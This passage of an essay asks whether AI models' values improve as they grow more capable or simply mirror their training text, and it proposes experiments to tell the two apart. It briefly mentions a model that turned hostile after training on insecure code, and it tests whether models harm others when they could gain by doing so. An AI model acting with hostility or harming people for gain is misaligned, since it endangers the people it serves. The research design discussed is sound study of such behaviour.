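Mazeika and colleagues also report that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger. This doesn't necessarily mean that intelligent minds arrive at the same values, because large models learn from much the same text and their developers then train them to be much the same kind of assistant. Larger models may agree more because they have learned this shared material better, just as students who have all read the same textbook agree more the better they have studied it, whether or not the textbook is right.

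To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the training text and the model's size independently. They could prepare two collections of writing that teach the same languages, mathematics and science but come from societies that admire different conduct, such as charity in one and successful cattle raids in the other. They could then train small, medium and large models on each collection, several times over, and measure how differently the models behave when they could gain by harming someone.

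If intelligence itself improves values, the two groups should become more alike as the models get larger, and the raiders' models should start to object to raiding. If values come from the training text, larger models should reproduce their own society's values more faithfully, and the gap between the groups should stay the same or widen. The researchers might also find that they can't remove a society's values from its writing without removing much of its knowledge, which would be the best evidence yet for Heylighen's view.

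Training large models from scratch is very expensive, so a smaller experiment may be more realistic. Researchers could take a model that became hostile after training on insecure code, train it in mathematics until it is clearly more capable, and then test whether it has become kinder. Any new training might weaken the effects of the earlier training, so they would also need to give a second hostile copy the same amount of training on problems it can already solve. If intelligence improves values, the copy that became more capable should end up kinder than the other.
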